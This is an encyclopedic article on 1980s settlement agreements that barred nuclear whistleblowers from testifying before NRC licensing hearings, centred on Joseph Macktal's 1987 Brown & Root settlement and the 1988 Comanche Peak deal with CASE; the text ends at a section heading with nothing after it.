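# Settlement agreements that silenced nuclear whistleblowers, and the NRC rule that banned them

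## Nuclear whistleblower law and licensing hearings before 1987

A restrictive settlement agreement ends a legal dispute and limits what one side may tell regulators, courts or licensing hearings. In the 1980s, companies that built and ran nuclear power plants in the United States settled with workers who had accused them of retaliation for raising safety concerns. The workers dropped their claims in exchange for money, and some also accepted a silence clause, a promise to withhold information from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, or from the hearings on whether a plant could start up. The NRC banned such clauses in 1990.

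A worker may settle a claim for lost wages for whatever the company will pay. But the same worker may know about a bad weld, which matters to people who live near the plant and take no part in the negotiation. In a 1989 ruling, *Polizzi v. Gibbs & Hill*, the Secretary of Labor reasoned that whistleblowers can expose dangers to the public as well as wrongs done to themselves. A later Secretary quoted the passage in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993).

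### Section 210

Congress added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act in 1978. The responsible Senate committee reasoned in *S.Rep. No. 95-848* (1978) that employees and union officials could help make sure employers obeyed the Atomic Energy Act. It modeled the section on the Clean Air Act, the federal water pollution law and a coal mine safety statute. Section 210 forbade employers to fire workers, or treat them worse in pay or conditions, for what lawyers call protected activity. "Employer" included licensees (companies that hold an NRC licence), applicants for a licence, and the contractors and subcontractors of either. Including contractors mattered a great deal because their employees did much of the building on construction sites.

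The U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992) shows the statute's original wording marked up with later changes. The original text explicitly protected workers who testified in a proceeding under the nuclear statutes, as well as those who started a proceeding or assisted in one or "in any other action to carry out the purposes" of those statutes. It also protected workers who were about to do any of these things.

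The courts of appeals disagreed about whether Section 210 protected workers who complained only to their own bosses. The leading case came from Comanche Peak, a plant under construction in Texas. Charles Atchison inspected work there for the builder, Brown & Root, and wrote nonconformance reports, which are internal notices that work does not meet its specification. Brown & Root fired him in April 1982. An administrative law judge at the Labor Department found that the company had fired him because of his reports, but also that he had lied on his job application and that she could believe nothing he said without corroboration. The Secretary of Labor upheld her decision except for giving him his job back. In December 1984 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, overturned the ruling. Judge Jolly wrote in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984) that Section 210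 protected people who took their information to the government and did not cover purely internal reports.

The Ninth and Tenth Circuits disagreed, holding that internal complaints were protected, and the Supreme Court left the conflict unresolved in 1986 when it declined to hear *Kansas Gas and Elec. Co. v. Brock*. Congress did not settle the question in the workers' favour until 1992. Until then the Secretary continued to treat internal complaints as protected, but an appeal from a Texas case would go to the Fifth Circuit. The safe course for a worker at Comanche Peak was therefore to go to the NRC or to a hearing, which a silence clause could forbid.

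### From complaint to settlement

A worker had thirty days to complain to the Labor Department. Brown & Root dismissed William Dunham, who worked in the coatings department at Comanche Peak, on 26 August 1983, and he filed on 23 September, two days before the deadline, according to Feldman's *Recommended Decision and Order*. General Electric told Vera English, a laboratory technician at one of its fuel plants, of its final decision against her on 15 May 1984 and ended her employment on 30 July, and she complained on 24 August, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. That was 25 days after she lost her job but 101 days after the decision. Courts generally count from the day the worker learns of the decision, and the Secretary of Labor dismissed her claim as late, according to *English v. General Electric Company* by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group.

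The Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division investigated first. If either side disputed its finding, an administrative law judge held a hearing, much like a trial, but could only recommend a result. The Secretary of Labor made the final decision and could order the company to reinstate the worker with back pay and to pay damages and legal costs. The losing side could then go to a federal court of appeals.

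The process was supposed to take ninety days from the complaint to the Secretary's order. In Carolyn Larry's case against Detroit Edison, the judge recommended a decision in October 1986, but the Secretary did not issue hers until June 1991. A worker without a salary had good reason to accept a cash settlement instead of waiting. In *Preserving the Free Flow of Information to the Commission* (1989), the record of its later rulemaking, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it generally supported settlements because they could give workers a remedy without litigation.

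Settling a Section 210 complaint differed from settling an ordinary lawsuit, in which the two sides can usually agree terms and walk away. The statute let the Secretary close a case without a ruling only on the basis of a settlement "entered into by the Secretary" and the company, with the participation and consent of the worker. That left three ways out, as Judge Wisdom (1991) explained in *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor*: an order granting relief, an order denying it, or a settlement to which company, worker and Secretary all agreed. (The case concerned Joseph Macktal, an electrician who had agreed not to testify about Comanche Peak.)

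Congress had taken the consent requirement from the Safe Drinking Water Act, and according to Wisdom it wanted to stop the Secretary from bargaining away the worker's interests. Because the Secretary also had to agree to any settlement, the Secretary could reject one that suited both the company and the worker at the public's expense.

But the Secretary could refuse a settlement only after seeing it. The lawyers negotiated the terms without the department and then asked the administrative law judge to dismiss the case, sometimes without handing over the text. The Secretary did not rule until July 1989, in *Polizzi*, that judges had a duty to review a settlement before dismissing a complaint. A secrecy clause could also hinder review. In the case behind the U.S. Department of Labor's *Ruud v. Westinghouse Hanford Company* (1997), the company cited one as its reason for keeping the settlement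 from the Secretary.

### The Labor Department and the NRC

The Labor Department could get a worker's job back but had no power over reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could refuse, suspend or revoke a licence and fine the licence holder, but it could not award pay to workers. The two agencies set out this division in a memorandum of understanding, *MOU Between the NRC and DOL* (1982), which described their responsibilities as complementary.

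The NRC also had its own rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7, under which it could punish a licensee for retaliation by its contractors. The NRC maintained that it could use this power before the Labor Department had found any violation, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*. But under the procedures that accompanied the memorandum, the NRC would not normally open an investigation while the Labor Department was conducting one, or after the department had found no violation.

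Those procedures also covered settlements, in a single sentence. If a worker and an employer reached an agreement, the Labor Department would notify the NRC, even though the department would not then investigate. The sentence did not mention sending the terms, so the NRC could be notified of an agreement that restricted what a worker could say about reactor safety without anyone there reading it.

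### Comanche Peak and its licensing hearing

The Texas Observer's *Critical Compromise* (1989) reported that Comanche Peak is about 75 miles southwest of Dallas. Texas Utilities Generating Company, part of the group later known as TU Electric, owned it with several smaller partners. Brown & Root was the prime contractor, and the engineering firm Gibbs & Hill also worked on the project. According to TU Electric's chronology, the utility applied on 27 February 1978 for a licence to operate two reactors.

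Under section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests a licence might affect could ask for a public hearing. The NRC then appointed an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges, which decided whom to admit as a party. Outsiders admitted to the case were called intervenors. They put forward contentions, which were specific reasons not to license the plant, and the board heard evidence on those it accepted. Utilities had reason to dread hearings because they could delay a licence. Environmental Law Reporter (1981) described two court decisions that widened public participation as worsening a "licensing logjam".

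In June 1979 the board admitted all three groups that had asked to intervene at Comanche Peak: the Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE), Citizens for Fair Utility Regulation (CFUR), and the Texas branch of the community organisation ACORN. A year later it accepted 25 contentions. ACORN left in 1981 and CFUR in March 1982, leaving only CASE. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1989), only Contention 5 remained by 1984. That contention alleged that the utility had not followed its own quality controls, and that the NRC therefore could not find the plant fit to operate.

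Contention 5 made workers valuable as witnesses. D Magazine reported that Juanita Ellis, the president of CASE, took affidavits from every former worker who would give her one and sent them to the NRC and later to the board. The board also received evidence from retaliation cases. In January 1983 it called the exhibits and testimony from Atchison's Labor Department case "relevant and necessary" to a complete record on quality control. A complaint that settled before its hearing would leave no such exhibits or testimony for the board to use.

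A worker with a concern could tell an NRC inspector, as many did, or testify at a licensing hearing. If the worker went to an inspector, the NRC staff decided what to check and wrote up the answer in an inspection report. The worker could ask for confidentiality, and intervenors could not question anyone. At a hearing, the worker testified under oath, every party could cross-examine, and the board had to base its decision on a record that included the testimony. In Texas Utilities Generating Company's *Applicants' Brief on the Effect on This Proceeding of the Recommended Decision* (1983), the utility insisted on these hearing rights because it wanted to cross-examine its accusers. It also acknowledged that the board had expressed scepticism about the NRC staff's investigation of Atchison's dismissal and was free not to rely on it.

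A tip may well be the better way to report a single bad weld, because someone can then inspect it. Texas Utilities Generating Company told the board that it had reinspected every weld Atchison had passed. But the board also had to consider whether managers had frightened inspectors out of writing reports, which reinspecting the welds could not show.

By 1984 a separate panel was hearing evidence on allegations of intimidation. *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact on Allegations of Intimidation* (Mizuno, Bachman and Berry, 1984) describes its procedure. The panel told CASE to name its witnesses by late June. It then ordered seven simultaneous depositions a day for two weeks in July, to replace at least part of the oral testimony it would otherwise have heard. CASE first had to show that management knew of incidents that workers might have taken as discouragement from reporting defects. Only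 then did the utility have to show that it had responded reasonably.

In response, the utility's witnesses described a 1979 survey in which a review board interviewed between 150 and 200 inspectors, and a later programme that included an anonymous hotline and a letter from the president in every pay packet. The staff lawyers summarised both sides but drew no conclusion because NRC investigators were still at work. Under the order of proof, CASE could not begin without workers willing to talk, and each worker who agreed not to appear weakened its case on the last issue blocking the utility's licence.

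### What a settlement could ask for

Nearly every settlement contains a release, in which the worker gives up claims arising from the job. This does the public little harm, since the worker can still talk to anyone. A release that also covers future claims is worse, because the company could retaliate again without facing a claim from the worker. The U.S. Department of Labor's digest lists such waivers among the terms that have raised objections.

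Secrecy about the amount is similarly mild, because the NRC doesn't need to know what a worker was paid. Secrecy about the whole agreement is more serious, because it can hide the other terms. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, whether or not the criticism is true or confidential. Even if the clause doesn't mention regulators, a cautious worker might wonder whether a report to the NRC counts as criticism. In later guidance, quoted in Zuckerman Law's *Does OSHA prohibit gag clauses in settlement agreements?*, the Labor Department treats broad clauses like this as an indirect restriction that could discourage people from reporting.

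Under a ban on voluntary testimony, a worker may still speak to inspectors but will not appear at a hearing unless ordered to by subpoena. This can deprive the board and the intervenors of a witness they need to question, even if the worker's information still reaches NRC staff. In *Polizzi*, the clause expressly left the worker free to take every safety concern to the NRC, but the Secretary rejected the argument that the NRC therefore lost nothing.

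Some agreements also required the worker to resist a subpoena. An intervenor that knew the worker's name and subpoenaed them would therefore face a legal fight with its own witness.

The most restrictive terms limited contact with the regulator. In February 1989 Connecticut Light & Power proposed a settlement to John Delcore, a former electrical foreman at its Millstone plant. As Judge Heaney (1996) recounted in *Connecticut Light & Power Company v. Secretary of United States Department of Labor*, it would have barred him from appearing voluntarily as a witness or party against the company, required him to resist compulsory process, and restricted what he told the NRC and how. Delcore objected, and the company broke off the talks. It later described such provisions as commonplace.

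Under the general legal doctrine for promises like these, courts refuse to enforce a contract term that harms the public interest, even if both sides signed willingly. Such a term is void as against public policy. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, courts weigh the interest in enforcing the promise against the policy it violates. A court may also sever the clause, which means striking it out and enforcing the rest, if it was not an essential part of the bargain.

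The doctrine mostly helps workers who have already broken the promise or are ready to. A worker who has signed an agreement, spent the money and been told by a lawyer that the clause is binding will probably keep quiet, so no court will be asked to strike out the clause.

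## The 1987 agreement that barred Joseph Macktal from testifying about Comanche Peak

Joseph Macktal started work at Comanche Peak at the end of January 1985 as an electrician for Brown & Root, and was for a time an electrical foreman there. In an affidavit sworn in September 1988, he listed the problems he had noticed at the plant: contaminated stainless steel conduit, falsified training sheets, poor records of documents and materials, badly designed and installed safety circuits, and improper changes to equipment that suppliers had delivered. Griffin (1988), a lawyer for the citizens' group CFUR, filed the affidavit and the settlement agreement with the NRC.

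According to Judge Wisdom, Macktal went six times between October 1985 and January 1986 to SAFETEAM, an in-house programme that investigated employees' safety concerns. Macktal swore that managers then demoted and harassed him. At the start of January 1986, Brown & Root gave him a report that he had been absent or left early on fifteen days in 1985, five of them in December. Its written policy allowed dismissal for three missed days in thirty. Macktal replied in writing that managers were applying the policy more strictly to him because he had reported safety problems, and asked to be "relieved of my duties" until the NRC and two labour agencies could resolve the matter. Brown & Root treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site.

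Macktal soon contacted Juanita Ellis of CASE, who put him in touch with Billie Garde of the Government Accountability Project (GAP). GAP took whistleblower cases jointly with another non-profit, Trial Lawyers for Public Justice. Garde later gave her account under oath in the NRC's *Investigative Interview of Billie Pirner Garde* (1989), after Macktal waived the confidentiality of his lawyers' advice. She was in her third year of law school when she took the case, and qualified as a lawyer in September 1986. Anthony Roisman of Trial Lawyers, who had far more experience, joined her about ten days before the hearing. Garde and Roisman also represented CASE in the licensing hearing, so Macktal was both their client and a possible witness for another client.

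Macktal filed his Section 210 complaint on 3 February 1986, and that year he described his concerns to NRC staff in confidential interviews. In March Brown & Root offered to take him back as an ordinary electrician without back pay, and he refused. The Labor Department's investigators found no merit in his claim, so he asked for a hearing, which Judge Vivian Murray was to hold in Dallas on 18 November.

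In Texas, *Brown & Root v. Donovan* ruled out claims based on internal complaints alone, and Macktal had not gone to the NRC until after he left. Garde planned to argue that SAFETEAM had taken on the NRC's role by inviting safety allegations, or that Macktal was clearly about to go to the NRC. She told the NRC that Judge Murray refused to hear evidence on either theory, and that he would ask Macktal whether he had contacted any government body before he left and dismiss the case if he said no. Nobody transcribed that discussion, but Wisdom also recorded that Murray encouraged the two sides to settle.

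They reached an oral agreement the same day, and the lawyers signed a written version dated 2 January 1987. The two dates probably explain why a later Labor Department order places the settlement in 1986, while NRC papers and Taylor (1990), *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root*, place it in January 1987.

### Paragraph 3

Much of the agreement was ordinary. Macktal dropped his claims, and Brown & Root admitted no wrongdoing. The company agreed to replace his termination slip with one stating he had left for personal reasons, and to tell future employers only his dates, job titles and pay.

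Paragraph 3 dealt with testimony. In it, the lawyers Garde and Roisman and their organisations first promised not to call Macktal as a witness, or join him as a party, in any administrative or judicial proceeding in which any of them opposed the companies behind Comanche Peak. They also promised not to prompt any other lawyer, party, agency or tribunal to call him.

Macktal promised not to appear voluntarily as a witness or party "in any such proceeding". If he was subpoenaed, he had to notify Brown & Root's lawyer in writing immediately and take "all reasonable steps" to resist the subpoena, including any that Brown & Root suggested.

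The word "such" limited the promise to cases in which his former lawyers or their organisations were on the other side. This limit excluded little, because they represented CASE, the last remaining intervenor, and most of the other Comanche Peak whistleblowers, as Macktal's new lawyers argued in a brief that Griffin also filed. The new lawyers gave the example of a worker named Hasan, who had testified in his own Labor Department case that SAFETEAM leaked workers' names to management. When Hasan's counsel asked Garde, who was also working on the case, for a witness to support him, she did not name Macktal because, the new lawyers alleged, the settlement prevented her. If so, the clause hurt Hasan, who had never agreed to it.

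Paragraph 3 may not have stopped Macktal from talking to NRC staff. It did not mention inspectors or investigators, and a private interview with an inspector is not obviously an appearance as a witness in a "proceeding". Macktal swore, however, that the agreement stopped him from taking additional safety concerns to the NRC. The narrower reading fits the words better, but he would have had trouble getting advice on it because he had also promised to keep the terms secret. If he broke that promise before 1995, Brown & Root could sue to recover the whole payment with interest and legal fees. Even calling the settlement "generous" counted as disclosure. He could discuss the agreement with Garde and Roisman, and disclose it under legal compulsion once Brown & Root had had a chance to object, but there was no exception for asking the NRC or an independent lawyer what he was allowed to do.

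Macktal could still be called to testify. Garde pointed out that Ellis had not signed the agreement and could call him for CASE, and that Judge Bloch of the licensing board often called witnesses himself. But Macktal would have had to resist the subpoena, and CASE's lawyers could not suggest to anyone that he be called.

The clause probably did not hide an unknown defect. Macktal swore that he had withheld concerns about a type of wiring, back-up safety systems and SAFETEAM's treatment of confidential sources. But Garde said that Macktal had worked from a three-page outline of his concerns when he spoke to the NRC in 1986, and that she knew of nothing he had left out. NRC staff who interviewed him in 1989 heard no new safety issues, according to Taylor. The clause did, however, prevent the board from watching the parties question a man who said that managers had intimidated him.

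### Why both sides accepted the clause

Brown & Root said it had paid to limit its litigation costs, and the clause was meant to spare it from defending against Macktal's labour complaint in another forum. It also said he had had ample opportunity to give the NRC safety information before he signed, according to The Washington Post's *Nuclear Workers' Silence Probed* (1989).

Garde remembered a similar explanation from Richard Walker, the Brown & Root lawyer who proposed the clause. Walker complained that workers she and Roisman represented kept settling and then appearing in other cases, and that his client was asking why it had bothered to pay them. An ordinary release would not have solved this, because a worker who signed one could still testify. The company's stated motive is believable, but the clause was still harmful, because one of those other cases was the licensing hearing, where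 Macktal's treatment was evidence about whether the plant's quality controls could be trusted. Keeping the labour dispute out of that hearing meant keeping out that evidence as well.

Garde suspected that the companies had a further reason, though she told the NRC that this was a hypothesis. CASE's earlier evidence of intimidation came from 1984 and before. Macktal had worked at the plant in 1985 and could have testified that intimidation continued while the utility was reinspecting and rebuilding it. By Garde's figures, the plant had cost $3.5 billion in autumn 1984 and about $10 billion by 1989, so another adverse finding could have been very expensive.

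Garde said CASE's lawyers accepted the agreement because they were "not giving up anything". CASE had already presented between 30 and 45 whistleblowers, whom it had screened closely, and she and Roisman had decided not to call Macktal because she thought he would do badly under cross-examination. He had told her, for example, that his supervisor had written on his termination slip that he had been harassed into resigning. She said it emerged before the hearing that Macktal had written this himself.

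Weeks before the hearing, an opposing lawyer had also told her that Macktal had been meeting Brown & Root's president, Lewis Austin, without telling her. By her account, Macktal said Austin had offered him $15,000 to settle and publicly dismiss GAP. Macktal later alleged that Austin wanted him to forget about Comanche Peak and move to Arizona, but NRC investigators concluded that Austin had only offered to settle the labour case.

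The NRC investigator who questioned Garde, Virginia Van Cleave, said several times that she could not understand how one clause could benefit both CASE and Brown & Root. It could do so because Brown & Root may have feared a witness whom CASE had privately decided not to use. The lawyers' position is harder to defend from Macktal's side. He swore that he had wanted to testify because he thought NRC staff had not dealt properly with his concerns, and that Garde and Ellis had told him in early 1986 that CASE would call him. The clause was also awkward for CASE. Lawyers often decide not to call a witness, but a binding promise to the other side meant that CASE's lawyers could not change their minds if the case changed.

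### The $35,000

Brown & Root wrote a $35,000 cheque jointly to Macktal and Garde. *NRC Knew of Whistle-Blower Payment* (Peterson, 1989) reported that Macktal got $15,000 and his lawyers $20,000. According to Wisdom, Brown & Root denied knowing how Macktal and his lawyers had divided the money.

Garde gave the NRC records of where the $20,000 went: $11,500 to GAP, $7,494 to Trial Lawyers and the remaining $1,006 or so to GAP's Midwest office. She put the case's expenses, such as travel and depositions, at about $13,000. That leaves roughly $7,000 in fees, which does not look excessive for a case that had run for most of a year and reached the day of its hearing.

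The people advising Macktal on the settlement offer had a conflict of interest, because they had their own reason to want him to accept it. GAP had paid the expenses itself and would get its money back at once if he settled. If he went on and lost, it would have to collect from an unemployed electrician. Offering a single lump sum made the conflict worse, because any money that went to the lawyers reduced what Macktal received. If he had won instead, Brown & Root might have had to pay his legal costs on top of his own award.

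Macktal's agreement with his lawyers required him to reimburse expenses if neither a settlement nor a court order provided legal fees. Garde conceded that it was unclear what would happen if he dropped the case. Macktal remembered the agreement as postponing any payment until the case was over. In his affidavit, he said Garde told him by telephone on 26 December 1986 that GAP had been unable to meet its payroll the week before and was waiting for the settlement money to pay its bills.

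### What Macktal and his lawyers said about the negotiation

Both sides agree that the lawyers negotiated in the judge's chambers on 18 November while Macktal waited outside. Macktal swore that Garde refused to let him in, but Garde said she had asked the judge to admit him and the judge had refused. Macktal also swore that both his lawyers told him he would have to pay GAP $12,000 before they would go on with the hearing, and that they would withdraw if he could not. Garde denied this and said her witnesses were there and she was ready to start. By her account, she and Roisman used notes on a legal pad to take Macktal through every term, including the promise not to testify, and at the end of the day he shook their hands and thanked them.

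Macktal expected the deal to be completed within thirty days, but it was not. By his account of the 26 December call, he told Garde that there was no settlement, that he wanted a trial and that he was going to the newspapers. He said she replied that he no longer had that option, that Brown & Root would sue him for breach, and that he had better be ready to pay GAP's expenses. He said under oath that Roisman warned him three days later that the companies would "pursue you to the ends of the earth" and collect a judgment from his wages. Garde remembered that Macktal was furious because the money, which he needed for a property deal, was late, and that he threatened to abandon the settlement only if he was not paid.

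The quoted call partly supports both Macktal and Garde. Macktal complained that the company had missed the deadline, as Garde said. But he also repeatedly demanded a trial, which is hard to reconcile with her statement that he never wavered, and she raised GAP's expenses as a reason not to back out. The excerpts are incomplete, and Macktal chose them. Garde maintained that neither lawyer had coerced him, though she acknowledged that he "may have felt pressured by the situation".

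Garde, Roisman and Walker signed the agreement that contained paragraph 3, but Macktal never did. Garde said that they had removed his signature line with his consent, to get him his cheque sooner, and admitted that sending him the papers would have added only a couple of days. Macktal did sign a general release, which gave up his claims and did not mention testimony. The copy of the release attached to his affidavit is dated 7 January 1987, the day after Murray recommended dismissing the case. Roisman posted him the signed agreement on 15 January.

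It is unclear whether Macktal objected to the settlement itself or only to the amount. Garde gave the NRC a note Ellis had made of a call from Macktal in August 1988, after newspapers reported that CASE had settled with the utility. According to the note, Macktal said he should have waited to settle his own case, which sounds like regret about money. But Macktal also swore that around June 1987 he had written to the Secretary of Labor, without a lawyer, asking for the settlement to be set aside because he had signed the release under duress. If he sent the letter then, he was complaining of coercion a year before he could have compared his settlement with CASE's. The letter did not mention the promise not to testify.

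The Secretary had already ordered both sides, on 11 May 1987, to submit the agreement within thirty days, signed by Macktal personally. The department sent Macktal's copy of the order to GAP's address, and he swore that he did not learn of it until August 1988. Brown & Root asked the Secretary to reconsider, arguing that private parties could settle without his review. Garde refused to join that motion, but she did not submit the agreement and told the Secretary that she would wait for his ruling. Macktal's new lawyers submitted the text in September 1988, about twenty months after his old ones had signed it. The Secretary had still not ruled on the motion when Garde was interviewed in October 1989.

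A year later Macktal sued Garde, Roisman and their organisations for malpractice and fraud. Penn (2000), in *MacKtal v. Garde*, dismissed the suit without deciding whether they had coerced him into settling. A client suing for malpractice had to show that he would have won the original case. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that Macktal had no valid claim against Brown & Root, which supported his lawyers' prediction that he would lose. Macktal argued that even a losing case might have settled for more, but Penn found no legal authority for such a suit.

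### Meddie Gregory's release

Garde drafted the Macktal settlement in December 1986 and left out the promise not to testify that Walker's side had asked for. She modelled it on Brown & Root's earlier settlement with Meddie Gregory, who had worked with quality records at Comanche Peak. Gregory gave information to the NRC in confidence between March and June 1984, and Brown & Root laid her off that July. Her Section 210 complaint was much stronger than Macktal's because she had gone to the government before she lost her job. The Labor Department's investigators found in her favour in September and ordered the company to reinstate her with back pay. Brown & Root appealed, and a judge heard the evidence on 13 November 1984.

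Soon afterwards doctors diagnosed Gregory with terminal cancer, and the hospital would not operate without insurance or a promise of payment. Garde described what followed in an affidavit supporting Roisman (1987), *Motion for Reconsideration*. Garde tried the veterans' health service and a local bank without success, then asked Brown & Root to restore Gregory's insurance until the judge ruled. The company would do so only if Gregory released all her claims, and she accepted. Gregory got a nominal reinstatement without pay, which qualified her for insurance, along with a loan of $1,140 and help with an electricity bill, but no cash. Garde thought this was far less than Gregory's claim was worth. But she accepted that Brown & Root had acted within the law, and she credited its lawyer, Bruce Downey, with doing more for Gregory than he had to.

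In exchange, Gregory gave up every claim arising from her dismissal, against the plant's owners as well as Brown & Root. She could not, for example, join other former workers who were suing Brown & Root in federal court. There is no sign that the release limited her testimony. Roisman was attacking the settlement and had good reason to mention such a term, but he said specifically that his complaint was about her right to pursue her own claims. Because she settled after her hearing, there was a record of the evidence, which Garde said CASE intended to put before the licensing board. There was no such record in Macktal's case, because he settled on the day his hearing was due to begin.

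Gregory may have kept quiet anyway. Her insurance depended on a status that Brown & Root controlled, and Garde repeatedly advised her to do nothing the company could call a breach. Roisman told the board that he had not raised how she was treated earlier because even an arguable breach could have ended the insurance she needed for cancer treatment. In July 1987, shortly before she died, Gregory asked Garde to make sure the board learned why she had settled. Her lawyers explained this in their notice of withdrawal from her case, but the board struck out their accusations against Brown & Root as inappropriate in such a filing.

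## The 1988 deal that closed the Comanche Peak hearing

On 28 June 1988 TU Electric signed a settlement agreement with the Citizens Association for Sound Energy (CASE), the only intervenor left in the Comanche Peak licensing hearing. Two days later they and the NRC staff signed a joint stipulation that gave CASE a new role monitoring the plant. CASE gives these dates in *CASE's Response to Portions of Petitioners' Motion to Stay Issuance* (1993), which defends the deal. On 13 July the licensing board heard comments at a public meeting and dismissed the case, and both documents took effect.

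CASE gave up Contention 5, its claim that the utility had not followed its own quality controls. It also dropped out of a second case, begun in 1986, about the utility's request for more time to build the first reactor. The law requires a hearing on an operating licence only if someone asks for one. Once CASE withdrew, the NRC could license the plant without anyone cross-examining the utility's witnesses.

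In return, Juanita Ellis, the president of CASE, and its lawyer Billie Garde got two of the nine seats on the Operations Review Committee, which oversaw safety at the plant. The Texas Observer reported that they would serve for five years or until a year after the second reactor began commercial operation. TU Electric also promised to consult CASE on changes to the plant and to tell it what inspections found, according to Posey in D Magazine.

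TU Electric agreed to pay CASE $4.5 million for almost a decade of expenses, some of them Ellis's own. It also promised to try in good faith to settle whistleblowers' claims for up to $5.5 million in all, according to Taylor (1990), in *Completed OI Investigation Regarding Alleged Improprieties by Brown & Root*. The reported total of $10 million was therefore a maximum, and more than half of it was for workers. The licensing board published the agreement in full with its order, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission pointed out in *Receipt of Petition for Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (1992). Aronson (1989), in *The Co-opting of CASE*, was therefore wrong to tell readers of The Nation that CASE itself had received a secret payment of $10 million.

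Reports differ on how many workers shared the $5.5 million. Senate staff counted 11, according to *Senate panel to study Comanche Peak pacts* (Korosec, 1989), while The Texas Observer put the number at about 50 the following month. The counts may differ because the deal also covered people who had helped CASE in the hearing, and CASE did not name them until mid-1989.

### The arguments over the deal

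"We've won," Ellis told Posey. CASE's main remaining complaint had been that the utility had not tested whether the tens of thousands of supports for the pipes that carry coolant to the reactors could withstand the stress of pipes expanding in an accident. By July 1988 the whistleblowers advising CASE thought the utility's redesign looked good. At the hearings planned for August, Ellis could have contested only how the utility carried out the redesign, and intervenors often learned of NRC inspectors' findings weeks or months late. On the committee she would learn of them sooner. Garde thought an intervenor could never ultimately stop a plant, but could make it safer along the way.

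Ellis said in The Texas Observer (1989) that a letter from William Counsil, who ran the utility's nuclear operations, mattered most to her. Counsil credited CASE with revealing design deficiencies that nobody else, including TU Electric, had fully recognised. Ellis told Posey that she had never asked for money and that the utility had offered it.

The workers also had reason to accept the deal. After *Brown & Root v. Donovan*, a Texas worker who had complained only to managers could probably hope for no more than a negotiated payment.

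Betty Brink of CFUR, the citizens' group that had left the hearing in 1982, thought the utility had bought off its critics cheaply. The $10 million was about 0.1 per cent of the plant's cost. Brink still had questions about spent fuel and about Kapton, a wire insulation that the Navy had linked to fires, and she said nobody could litigate those issues without a hearing. NRC staff later answered her on Kapton by letter, but she could not cross-examine them.

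Other activists disagreed about the agreement. Joanne Doroshow, an associate of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, doubted it was worth anything, while Ken Bossong of Public Citizen wanted to wait a year or two before judging it. CFUR's Lon Burnam thought Ellis was worn out and had stopped involving other people. Some CASE members also objected. Barbara Boltz, the group's secretary in June 1988, later swore an affidavit describing her disagreements with the decision.

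A dispute over the scaling calculations used to calibrate the plant's instruments shows what CASE gained and lost. A worker had raised the problem in November 1987 and later settled a Labor Department complaint, but he kept working with CASE. Under the deal, TU Electric set up a special audit, and he and CASE's consultant took part. CASE then produced a 445-page report with 1,742 pages of attachments. The utility and NRC staff thought CASE was exaggerating the problem, but the utility made corrections, and in late 1991 NRC inspectors called its scaling programme a strength.

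CASE probably could not have examined one technical issue so closely in a hearing. But the dispute was still open when the NRC licensed the first reactor in 1990, and a licensing board that had accepted the issue as a contention could have held up the licence until it was resolved. CASE credited its evidence at the hearings with forcing a redesign and reinspection so large that the utility needed almost nineteen months after the dismissal to finish.

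As a monitor, CASE could still complain to the NRC. In January 1990 it asked the agency to make sure, before granting TU Electric a low-power licence, that the utility had a working programme for finding the root causes of problems. In June, Grimes (1990), who directed the NRC's Comanche Peak project, told CASE that a proposed fine against the utility satisfied another of its requests. The NRC responded to CASE, but decisions on its requests now lay with the agency's staff, whose judgement intervenors had challenged in the hearing.

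### Whether the 1988 settlements silenced workers

Critics called the payments "hush money", which would be accurate if the workers had promised not to talk. In December 1989 CFUR told NRC staff that they should check the individual settlements for clauses like Macktal's. James Lyons, who chaired the committee reviewing allegations about the plant, replied by letter on 30 January 1990. The Citizens Association for Sound Energy attached that letter to its 1993 filing.

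The staff had read every settlement and release in the Labor Department complaints pending at the time of the deal. TU Electric had settled three of the four complaints under agreements that explicitly left the workers free to take safety concerns to the NRC. One of these workers was still talking to the staff. The staff had also read every release from the Atchison plaintiffs, a group of former workers who had sued in the Texas courts. Those releases did not mention the NRC, but they did not restrict what the plaintiffs could tell the agency, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had explained this to them. Most of the plaintiffs had already testified about intimidation at the plant.

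The evidence is weaker for the people who had helped CASE in the hearing, because the staff read only a sample release for them. It contained no restriction, and the utility routinely told people when they handed in their signed releases that they could still go to the NRC. The staff could have missed an unusual clause in one person's release, though there is no sign of one.

The staff looked for clauses like those in Macktal's agreement and the *Polizzi* settlement, which restricted testimony, so its finding covers testimony as well as private reports to inspectors. The finding is also consistent with Texas Utilities Electric's *Applicants' Reply to CFUR's First Supplement to Its August 11, 1988 Request* (1988), in which the utility told the Commission that workers who settled under the deal could still take part in a licensing proceeding. In May 1989 a company spokesman told Korosec that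 the other agreements were "even less" restrictive than Macktal's, which could mean that they restricted something. But the staff had read the documents, so its account is the better evidence.

Later accusations changed little. In 1993 two opponents of the second reactor's licence submitted a handwritten statement by Ronald Jones, a former worker. They argued that Jones had received hush money and that information about 300 nonconformance reports had never reached the NRC. CASE answered that it knew of no restriction on Jones and understood him to be one of the Atchison plaintiffs whose releases the staff had read. Another worker had alleged in July 1988 that a secret settlement barred him from testifying. NRC investigators could not substantiate his claim, but they had never managed to interview him and so relied on documents.

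So the documents do not show that TU Electric bought individual workers' silence in 1988. It had less need to, because its deal ended the licensing hearing that Brown & Root had paid Macktal to stay out of. Even workers who kept the right to testify no longer had a licensing board to testify to. CFUR also alleged that the workers' payments had depended on CASE withdrawing. The staff did not dispute that the two negotiations were linked, but concluded that the link had not stopped safety information from reaching the NRC. That is probably correct as far as the staff's own files go, but it does not address the objection that Garde represented both CASE and many of the whistleblowers, and that a deal closing the hearing would also get her other clients paid.

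### CFUR's petition and Macktal's affidavit

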